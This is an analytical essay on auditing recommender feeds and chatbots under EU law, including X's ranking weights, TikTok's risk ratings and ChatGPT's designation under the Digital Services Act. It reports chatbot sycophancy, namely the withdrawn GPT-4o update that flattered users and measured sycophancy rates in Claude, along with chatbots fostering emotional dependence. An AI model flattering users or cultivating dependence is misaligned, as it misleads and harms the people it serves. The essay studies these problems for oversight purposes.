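# What Audits of Recommender Systems Imply for the Oversight of Conversational Assistants

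## How feeds and chatbots are optimized, and what an audit would look for

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the products in a shop's search results. A conversational assistant, or chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, writes answers. Companies build and tune both kinds of system to increase some quantity, called the optimization target, which users can rarely see and the company may never state. Researchers and regulators have spent years developing methods to find a feed's target from outside the company and measure the feed's effects on people. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation 2022/2065, makes several of these methods legal duties. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest of these duties, making it the first chatbot subject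 to them. It is now a practical question whether methods made for feeds can show what a company optimizes a chatbot for and how that affects users in private conversation.

### A feed's ranking formula

A large platform has far too many items to score them all at every visit, so it first retrieves a set of candidates and then ranks them, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) explain in *Agentic AI*. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest case to follow because it has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the path of a single post through the 2025 version and found that the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. Filters remove posts that are too old or that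 the user has already seen. Finally, the system adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

The ranking itself comes down to one line of arithmetic. Write *p* for the predicted probability of an action and *w* for the weight the company gives that action:

score = (*w*-like × *p*-like) + (*w*-reply × *p*-reply) + … and so on through the list of actions

Each of these actions is an engagement signal, meaning a recorded user action that steers the system. Blocking an author or reporting a post is also an engagement signal, but it has a negative weight. A model learns from past behavior to estimate the probability of each action for each user and post. People at the company choose the weights, so the weights are the place to look to find out what a feed is for. They are the same for all users except those in experiments.

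An example with two posts shows how much a single weight can affect ranking. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code X released in August 2026, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. When two people follow each other, the weight on replies to their original posts rises to 20. Suppose a user follows a friend, who follows her back and has posted holiday photos, and a commentator, who does not follow her back and has posted something infuriating. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out every action except likes and replies.

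| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 20 for mutual follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photos | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 |
| Commentator's provocation | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27 | 0.27 (unchanged) |

Raising the friend's reply weight from the ordinary value to the higher one moves the photos ahead of the provocation. The order changes once the weight passes 11. The posts, the user and the predictions stay the same.

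The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the counts of likes or replies a post has already received. JOPR stresses this because so many readers of the code got it wrong. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. A report has a weight of −234, but a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report lowers the score by only about 0.023, roughly as much as a 5% chance of a like raises it. After adding up the weighted probabilities, X applies further multipliers, such as reducing the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow to 0.75 of their original value.

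Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained this change to the reply weight in August 2026, writing that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He called the change a "15x boost", but the code adds 15 points to the existing 5, which is a fourfold rise. Bier was responding to a study of 715 American users, summarized in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers asked users about their values, then compared the feed X's software selects with the feed of accounts the users had chosen to follow. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts in line with them. People reply to posts that anger them, so a system that treats replies as a sign of interest will show them more such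 posts.

People can know what a system optimizes for and still disagree about why its operator chose that target. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped optimizing mainly for clicks and moved to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in the literature: optimizing for clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, and longer sessions meant more advertising. Both can be true, but they differ on whose interests the change served, and an auditor could not decide between them by examining the ranking formula.

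### Where a chatbot's target lies

A chatbot composes each reply rather than ranking existing items, and the company shapes those replies at several stages, some of them long before the user types anything.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. It starts with a base model and trains it on examples of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Each score is called a reward signal, and OpenAI combines many of them, measuring among other things whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the company's written rules and is liked by users. Their relative weights matter a great deal. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down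 ratings as another reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

OpenAI publishes its written rules in a document called the Model Spec, which is a good guide to what the company says it wants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and concedes that training can lag behind it or teach behavior that contradicts it. The Spec also commits OpenAI to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. That commitment is about intent in training, so nobody can confirm it by reading the Spec, and testing the model's answers would confirm it only indirectly.

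With every chat, the company also sends the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. In the April 2025 case, OpenAI edited this prompt to make the model less flattering while it prepared to restore the older version, which shows that a company can change a model's behavior within hours and without retraining. Memory adds material from the user's earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Two people who type the same question may therefore be using systems that differ in ways neither can see.

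Companies then decide which version to ship using A/B tests, experiments that give two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare their behavior. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Engineers had made many candidates for that month's update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred one of these and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI released that one. The company's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to what they find useful, which is often true.

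Choosing among versions is itself a way of optimizing. Even if no reward signal refers to return visits, the candidates will differ somewhat, partly by accident, in how often they bring people back. If a company tests five candidates whose effects on return visits vary at random along a bell curve, and its test measures those effects well, the best of the five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The company then builds the next version on the winner and repeats the process. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. An auditor who examined only the reward signals would miss this selection pressure, though its strength relative to training is hard to judge from outside and may be modest with only a handful of candidates per round.

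An auditor can't read a chatbot's target directly, as one can read a feed's weights, partly because of timing. A feed's weights apply when the user opens the app, and each is attached to a named action. A chatbot's reward weights apply during training, which leaves a very large set of network parameters, none of them labelled "agreement with the user" or anything similar. The layers also interact. In its early assessment of the withdrawn update, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledges, in discussing the Spec, that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in situations that training never covered.

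Feeds and chatbots differ in degree here, because the probabilities in a feed's formula also come from a neural network whose workings nobody can read directly. Feeds are also starting to use language models. X's 2025 code uses Grok, the company's own chatbot model, to label posts as spam or "slop", but Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of those labels in the release.

### What changes when the object is a conversation

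Auditors of feeds rely heavily on many people seeing the same item. They can check who saw a post and who did not, and they often have a baseline for comparison. The Stanford researchers, for example, had the feed of accounts that users had chosen to follow. A chatbot's answer is generated once, for one person, and there is no pool of rejected answers to compare it with, so auditors can't say that it was amplified. They have to construct a comparison, perhaps by asking the same question with memory switched off or by putting it to an older version, and the result will depend on the comparison they choose.

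Anyone can read most posts on a public platform, but only the user and the company can see a chat, and the company may not look. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. When a company does look, it can find things an outsider would struggle to find. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. These two subjects were exceptions, so a tester who sampled coding questions, or even averaged across all subjects, could easily have concluded that there was little to worry about.

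Feeds and chatbots also differ in who writes the content. Other people write the posts in a feed, and the platform decides where they appear, so an auditor has the fairly narrow task of explaining why the platform showed a particular item to a particular user in that position. A chatbot's maker can't attribute the words to a third party, since its own system produced them. The fault may also be one that no filter for bad items would catch, because a reply can be accurate in every sentence and still do harm by responding warmly to a terrible plan or leaving out an objection.

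Harm from a feed can sometimes be traced to a single item, such as a video that encourages self-harm, though hours of scrolling may also do harm that no single post accounts for. In conversation, the harm that builds slowly is probably more important. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over a longer exchange. Harm may also build over months of use. Nolan (2025) reports on two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which heavier daily use of ChatGPT was correlated with more loneliness and dependence. This may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. But even if heavy use had a large effect, a test that grades one answer at a time would not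 detect it.

Feeds and chatbots both change constantly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that X's weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. An auditor can substitute the new weight and redo the calculation. But a new version of a chatbot may behave differently on any subject, including ones its makers were not thinking about. OpenAI admitted that it did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A finding about a chatbot therefore needs to include the date and version, and ideally the system prompt.

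### The European toolbox

The DSA's strictest rules apply to designated services, which are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has placed under these rules. A central term is systemic risk, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarizes as including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, public health, and people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Six of the DSA's articles matter most for audits.

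| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions |
| 34 | Designated services assess the systemic risks that their design, functioning and use create |
| 35 | Designated services take measures to reduce those risks |
| 37 | Designated services pay an outside firm for a yearly independent audit of their compliance |
| 38 | Designated services offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling |
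| 40 | Designated services give data to regulators and to vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved |

Articles 27 and 38 were written for recommender systems and fit chatbots awkwardly. The law firm Freshfields points out that the disclosure duty in Article 27 does not extend to search engines, the category the Commission chose for ChatGPT. The duties on risk, audits and data are broader because they cover the whole service. None of the six articles requires a company to publish its reward signals or the metrics it uses to pick a version.

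### Judging the evidence

Risk assessments, audits, outside tests and leaked documents are very different kinds of evidence, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: what was observed, who controls access to the evidence, whether it shows what the system is optimized for or only how it behaves, and whether the method works on private conversations.

Depending on the method, an auditor may observe a ranking, a single answer, a full conversation, a training document or a change in a person's life, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. A log of flattering replies can show that an assistant flattered users, but showing that the flattery harmed anyone takes further argument and usually more data.

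Who controls access to the data affects how far an audit's result can be trusted. A company can shape the finding without falsifying anything by choosing which records to hand over, and it can also refuse access. Bekavac and Mayer note that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

Most outside work has trouble inferring a system's target from its behavior. Bekavac and Mayer argue that methods that study outputs can show how a system behaves but not why, and they cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had inspected source code. In the example of the two posts above, an outsider who sees the provocation ranked first learns only that its weighted sum is larger. A heavy weight on replies would produce this order, but so would a light weight combined with a prediction that this user is almost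 certain to reply. More observations add more inequalities, but the outsider cannot separate the weights from the probabilities because both are unknown. Possible causes of a chatbot's flattery include a reward signal, the system prompt, memory and the choice of version, and each would need a different fix.

Evidence about how a system behaves, though, is as important as knowledge of what it is optimized for. OpenAI knew all its own reward signals in April 2025 and still released a sycophantic model. Its release process had no test that measured sycophancy.

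An audit method's value for private dialogue depends on how closely it can capture the conversations that matter, which may run for weeks, draw on memory and include things a person would tell nobody else. Researchers can invent such a user, which is less realistic, ask real users to hand over their chats, which reduces privacy, or rely on the company's own counts, which makes the audit less independent.

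## How far European law reaches a chatbot

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that already included Google Search and Bing. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, which looks things up on the web before the model answers. That is more than three times the threshold of 45 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The Commission will supervise the service together with Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator in Ireland, where ChatGPT has its EU establishment.

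Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that users of the search function are only a fraction of ChatGPT's European users. Most people know ChatGPT as something to talk to, and flattery and emotional dependence can develop in conversations that never use web search. It is still unsettled whether the new duties extend to those conversations.

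### Why a chatbot can count as a search engine

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). ChatGPT fits this definition only if it is an intermediary, searches the web and returns results.

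ChatGPT easily meets the part of the definition that requires a search engine to return results. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links and ChatGPT returns a few paragraphs, but the definition does not require links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for the designation six months before it happened, relies heavily on this point.

It is slightly less clear that ChatGPT searches "all websites", because it gets its results from outside search providers and content partners, and publishers can opt out. But Google also leaves out most of the web. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that it indexes some 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and they read "in principle" as allowing for such gaps. They also cite Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act, which suggests that a chatbot may be a search engine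 if it searches websites and merges the results into one answer. Recitals explain a law and are not binding on their own, but this one describes ChatGPT's search mode almost exactly.

It is much harder to say whether ChatGPT is an intermediary. The DSA governs companies that transmit or store information for other people, and it divides them into conduits, caching services and hosting services without specifying which of these a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service, meaning one that stores information provided by users at their request. Philipp Hacker and colleagues had objected in 2023 that users of a generative model request text and hardly provide any, because the model writes it. Lorente and Gardhouse concede this for the answers, but reply that users provide the prompts, which ChatGPT has to store to keep a conversation going.

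That reply may cover too many services, since nearly any online service with a history page stores what people type into it. But Google Search has the same classification problem, and the Commission designated it anyway. As of February 2026, no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog. Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their designations in the EU courts, and a similar challenge by OpenAI would probably depend on this point.

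### Two meanings of "hybrid"

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", meaning a system that responds to prompts in general and sometimes searches the web to do so. Lorente and Gardhouse instead use "hybrid" for a service that is partly a search engine and partly an online platform.

The argument that ChatGPT is an online platform rests on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for others. An online platform has to make users' information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Custom GPTs meet this condition if anyone can find them through ChatGPT's own search. Chats shared by link don't, because no public directory lists them, and neither do private chats. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Europeans use custom GPTs, so this argument doesn't yet establish that ChatGPT passes the 45 million threshold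 as a platform.

If ChatGPT were classed as a platform, it would fall under the disclosure duty in Article 27. But platforms also enjoy safe harbor, which means they are not liable for content their users upload. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are third-party material that OpenAI merely hosts. This is a good reason to avoid the label for the chatbot as a whole, but a weaker objection to Lorente and Gardhouse, who for now would apply the platform definition only to custom GPTs and don't claim that OpenAI hosts the answers.

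### Conversations without a web search

On the narrowest reading, the new duties cover ChatGPT only when it searches. The Next Web, citing Politico, gives the example of a user who asks which candidates are standing in a local election. The DSA should apply then, but it may not if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

There are reasonable arguments for this reading. The Commission counted users of the search function, and the definition is about searching websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat as a possible precedent, which the Commission designated for its social networking and not for its messaging. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, also thinks the strongest duties do not cover the risks of the chatbot itself, including emotional dependence and addictive design. She regards this as a defect and has asked the Commission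 for clarification.

The narrow reading would apply the law to only part of a conversation. Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT how many calories a girl her age needs, and it searches the web for an answer. She then talks with it about her weight for an hour, and it doesn't search again. OpenAI would have to assess the risks of the first answer but not those of the hour that followed. Because ChatGPT's software controls when it searches, the legal duty could start and stop within a conversation, and OpenAI could reduce its obligations by making the model search less often. Lorente and Gardhouse cite one estimate that 46% of prompts lead to a search. If that is about right, the narrow reading leaves out roughly half of what people ask.

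A broader reading relies on Article 34(1), which requires the risk assessment to cover the service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. The Commission's announcement gives this reading some support, because in it the Commission claims powers to investigate the functionalities behind ChatGPT and "any related system". The way ChatGPT works also supports this reading, since a user types into the same box whether or not a search follows, and earlier messages can shape what ChatGPT looks for and how it presents the result.

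OpenAI could accept that the chat function is a system related to search and still argue that it only has to assess how that function affects search, because not every use of a related system creates a search risk. If someone confides in ChatGPT about a divorce for months, the resulting dependence may have nothing to do with finding information.

The third possibility is that the designation covers all of ChatGPT. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* notes that the Commission named "simply" ChatGPT, without singling out the search function. Lorente and Gardhouse offer a legal argument for this reading. They say that a model answering from memory uses knowledge drawn from much of the internet, so it meets the same need as a search engine and the law should treat it as one. This argument works reasonably well for factual questions but badly for requests for comfort, role-play or help polishing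 a cover letter, which are not searches in any ordinary sense. The DSA also counts a search engine's users as people exposed to "indexed" information, and a model's parameters are an index only by analogy.

Reading chat as a related system seems the most defensible of the three. It does not stretch the meaning of "search", and it avoids a duty that applies to some answers but not others. In practice it would also provide most of what full coverage would, because the yearly audits and researchers' data requests are both tied to the risks in Article 34. But the Commission had not published the full decision when The Next Web reported on it in early September, and the first formal request for information to OpenAI may reveal more than the label does.

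Even the narrow reading would allow some scrutiny of the chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a proper assessment of search must examine how the model is designed and trained, since this affects the quality of the information people receive. OpenAI does not use a separate, untrained system to write its search answers. If a reward signal makes the model agreeable in conversation, it may well make the model agreeable when it summarizes web pages about a user's pet theory. Assessing that risk would require evidence about training, which would also be relevant to private chat but would not cover how months of chatting affect a person.

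### Is a generated answer a recommendation?

Article 3(s) of the DSA defines a recommender system as an automated system that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to users or to determine its order or prominence, including in response to a user's search. Part of ChatGPT's search function resembles this, because it selects web pages, cites some of them and puts some ahead of others. Vermeulen and Lemoine connect this selection with Recital 84, which names algorithmic amplification as a source of systemic risk.

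The text of the answer fits the definition of a recommender system less well. The definition implies that the information exists before the system suggests it, and a reply that consoles or flatters someone puts no items in order, though a chatbot arguably does suggest specific information when it recommends a restaurant or a treatment. The definition also refers to systems used by an "online platform", while ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, but Article 38 of the DSA, which requires an option without profiling, expressly includes very large search engines that use recommender systems. For ChatGPT, that option might be a search that ignores memory and past chats. It is hard to say what it would mean for a conversation, which depends on what the user has just said.

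The duty to assess risk depends little on whether ChatGPT counts as a recommender system. Article 34(2) requires services to consider the design of their recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", and a language model is an algorithmic system. Even if OpenAI showed that ChatGPT's answers are not recommendations, it would still have to assess how the model produces them, at least within whatever part of ChatGPT the designation covers.

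### Chatbots inside platforms, and those outside

A chatbot can also come under the DSA's strictest duties through a platform that contains it. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been built into a social network, "as Grok is". The chatbot then needs no designation of its own, and the platform has to treat it as a part of the service that can create risks.

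The Commission is using this route against X. In January 2026 it opened formal proceedings over Grok, after people used the chatbot to make sexualized images of real people, including images that may amount to child sexual abuse material. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X sent it a risk report beforehand. The DSA requires an assessment before a service introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on its risks. At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation of X's recommender systems to include its switch to a ranking system based on Grok.

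This route avoids the argument about Article 3(j), but the case is a limited precedent for private dialogue. Grok's images could spread publicly on X, which is the kind of harm the DSA was meant to address. A user's growing dependence on Grok in a private chat is a different problem, even if the chat takes place in the X app. X's duties also don't automatically extend to Grok's own website and app.

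After the August decisions there were 28 designated services, and ChatGPT was the only standalone chatbot among them. Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek, the separate Gemini and Grok apps, and companion services such as Character.AI were not designated. Google's AI summaries are in a different position because they appear within Google Search, which is designated.

Some of these chatbots may have too few users. Others could qualify if they search the web and pass the threshold, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, has said it "will not hesitate" to designate more services that do. A companion app that offers an artificial friend and never searches the web is a search engine only on the broadest reading, however many users it has. The search engine category, which brought in ChatGPT, is therefore least suited to the products most openly built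 around a relationship. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, wants the EU to add "online chatbots" to the DSA as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027, and wants the Commission to designate large standalone chatbots as search engines in the meantime (CCDH, 2026).

### The AI Act's duties for models

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers some of the companies that the DSA does not, because its duties for general-purpose models do not depend on the number of European users. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, a term the AI Act defines differently from the DSA. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, the makers of such models have had to assess and reduce these risks. The Next Web reports that enforcement began in August 2026 and that the Commission questioned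 companies about their security procedures.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that follow the code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The typical case is an influence campaign, so the category is a poor fit for a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking. A chatbot that flatters millions of people one at a time, because training rewarded answers they liked, has no strategy or target. The code does mention influence that builds over many turns of conversation and that people can't easily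 detect, so a test for harmful manipulation could use some of the same material as a test for sycophancy.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained to Politico that the guidance puts "so-called existential risks" ahead of threats to people's fundamental rights. The Next Web says that a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is not a systemic risk under the AI Act. That is probably right about current practice but overstates the law. The Act's definition includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, and the code calls for companies to look for risks beyond the compulsory four. A company could identify dependence as one of these, though largely on its own initiative.

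The overlap between the two laws could also leave a gap. Recital 118 of the AI Act covers models embedded in services subject to the DSA's strictest rules. If such a service meets its DSA duties on risk, the corresponding AI Act duties should be presumed met, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This spares companies from assessing the same thing twice. But if the DSA assessment covers only search, and the AI Act assessment concentrates on weapons, hacking and mass manipulation, neither has to address the effects of long conversations on users. The Commission could use the recital's exception to argue for requiring companies to assess those effects under the AI Act.

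Article 5 of the AI Act also bans certain manipulative practices and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, whatever the size of the provider. The bans apply only when a practice distorts a person's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) observes that the EU did not design these bans with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

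### Two proposals on addictive design

The Commission proposed two laws in 2026 that come closer to the subject, the KIDS Act on September 17 and the Digital Fairness Act on November 11. Neither binds anyone until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text, and they may change it a great deal. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that both proposals use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, for the first time in an EU legislative text.

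The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit businesses from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new rule would apply to every trader with an online interface, and that the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain cross-border infringements. This would be a large change for chatbots, because the rule would cover Claude and Character.AI as well as ChatGPT, whether or not any of them counts as a search engine.

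The proposal relies at least partly on user control to address addictive design. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that it would add an off switch for addictive features. A draft that leaked two days before the Commission adopted the proposal also covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong interaction, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney. The leaked draft is weak evidence of the wording the Commission adopted.

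In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. An off switch has a further weakness with chatbots. A chatbot's maker could offer to turn off notifications, memory or the question at the end of every answer, just as a video app can turn off autoplay without otherwise changing. But warmth and agreeableness affect the wording of every reply, so they can't be removed by turning off a single feature. Reducing them would mean changing the system prompt or using a differently trained model, and then testing whether the change had worked.

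The KIDS Act proposal is more explicit about relationships, though only for minors. Article 14 would apply to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use, including products like ChatGPT. Roeingh reports that providers would have to avoid features and behaviors that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess risks before release and, except for the smallest companies, keep monitoring afterwards. A social network or game with a built-in chatbot could not activate it automatically or encourage minors to use it.

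The rule on memory is the easiest to check. A tester can use a child's account to tell a chatbot something on Monday and see whether the chatbot brings it up on Tuesday. The exception makes this check harder, but it is justified, because a chatbot that forgets a child's mention of suicidal thoughts may be more dangerous than one that remembers it.

Emotional dependence has no comparably simple test. Roeingh's example is a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and invites them to come back. Each of these could be harmless on its own, and a 10-year-old may react differently from a 17-year-old. Under the proposal, providers would nevertheless have to predict which designs are likely to turn attachment into dependence, although it does not define the boundary between the two.

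Roeingh also criticizes Article 14 for not expressly addressing how companies train their models, since training can produce the agreeable, humanlike manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the duty covers "system behaviors" regardless of their cause. A company whose training produced a clingy chatbot would still have to fix it. But a regulator who sees only the behavior would have trouble telling whether the company had removed the cause or just added a system prompt instruction that it could later delete.

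## Companies' own risk assessments

Under the DSA, the company that runs a service is the first to assess its risks. Companies have assessed their feeds since 2023, and OpenAI must now do the same for ChatGPT. TikTok's assessment for 2025 is useful to follow step by step because the Commission has examined the same risks with much better access and taken a harsher view.

### From severity to residual risk

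Companies must carry out the assessment under Article 34 of the DSA every year. They must consider how severe and probable each risk is, but the article sets no scale for either. The safeguards they adopt under Article 35 must be reasonable, proportionate and effective.

Companies commonly borrow a method from corporate risk management. They rate the severity and probability of a harm, and combine the two ratings into an inherent risk, meaning the risk if the company did nothing about it. They then list their safeguards, called mitigations, and rate the remaining, or residual, risk.

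The ratings are usually words such as "Medium", which rank risks without showing how far apart they are. If a risk falls from Medium-High to Medium, the company may have halved the harm or reduced it by a twentieth. An outsider can tell which only if the company also reports what it counted before and after.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators and the Commission, drew on the published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines for its latest yearly overview of systemic risks. The Board reports what companies wrote and does not judge whether they complied with the law. It also reminds companies that they should base their assessments on the best available science and test their assumptions with the people most affected. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, found that companies often mention such consultations without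 showing that the consultations changed a severity score or a safeguard.

### TikTok and "Concentrated Content"

TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for videos that may be harmless when seen occasionally but a problem when seen repeatedly. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that in 2025 the company rated the severity of this risk Medium-High and its probability Likely, which gave an inherent risk of Medium-High. After accounting for its mitigations, TikTok rated the residual risk Medium.

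TikTok gave those ratings as a single set for "Online Engagement Risks", a category that includes extended use and social comparison as well as Concentrated Content. It described separately how the risks arise for minors and for adults, but rated the two groups together. The same ratings therefore cover the risk to a 14-year-old recovering from an eating disorder and the risk to an adult who spends too long watching cooking videos, and nobody outside TikTok can work out what rating either risk would have received alone.

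TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that space out videos on the same theme, which it calls dispersion. TikTok's rules permit all of these videos. Yet to support the Medium rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

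Suppose a girl watches a few weight-loss videos, and 40 of the next 100 videos in her feed are about losing weight (the figures are invented). If dispersion works, the number might drop to 15. If TikTok instead removes a million videos that encourage self-harm, the number stays at 40, because none of the 40 broke a rule. The removals may well protect her from something worse, but they are a separate safeguard and don't show whether dispersion works.

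Even a count of the right videos would need a standard for comparison, and TikTok does not publish how much repetition it tolerates. It says only that it adjusts its tolerance to the latest information. A rule against showing two similar videos in a row would count as dispersion, but one theme could still fill half the feed. TikTok also reports how many people use its controls, but that number does not show whether their feeds changed.

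Other reviewers had similar trouble. ECNL (2026), a European civil society law organization, found that TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as Medium without describing the analysis behind the rating. Liberties and EPD called recommender systems the "least assessable" structural part of systemic risk in the companies' reports. KGI's *Measuring Risk* compared the mitigations that Meta and TikTok described in Europe with internal documents from American lawsuits, and found significant gaps between the descriptions and how well the measures worked.

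A company has some reasons to publish less than it knows. For example, exact thresholds could help spammers. TikTok may also have given regulators details that it left out of the public version, but the Commission, which had internal data and documents, was not satisfied either.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's addictive design, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that a company can answer before any decision. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time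 tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill.

A TikTok spokesperson called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform, as Stokel-Walker reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

A second case, announced on November 6, concerns the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. TikTok's software treats watching and liking as signs of interest, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Time spent on a diet video out of distress therefore counts the same as time spent on it out of pleasure.

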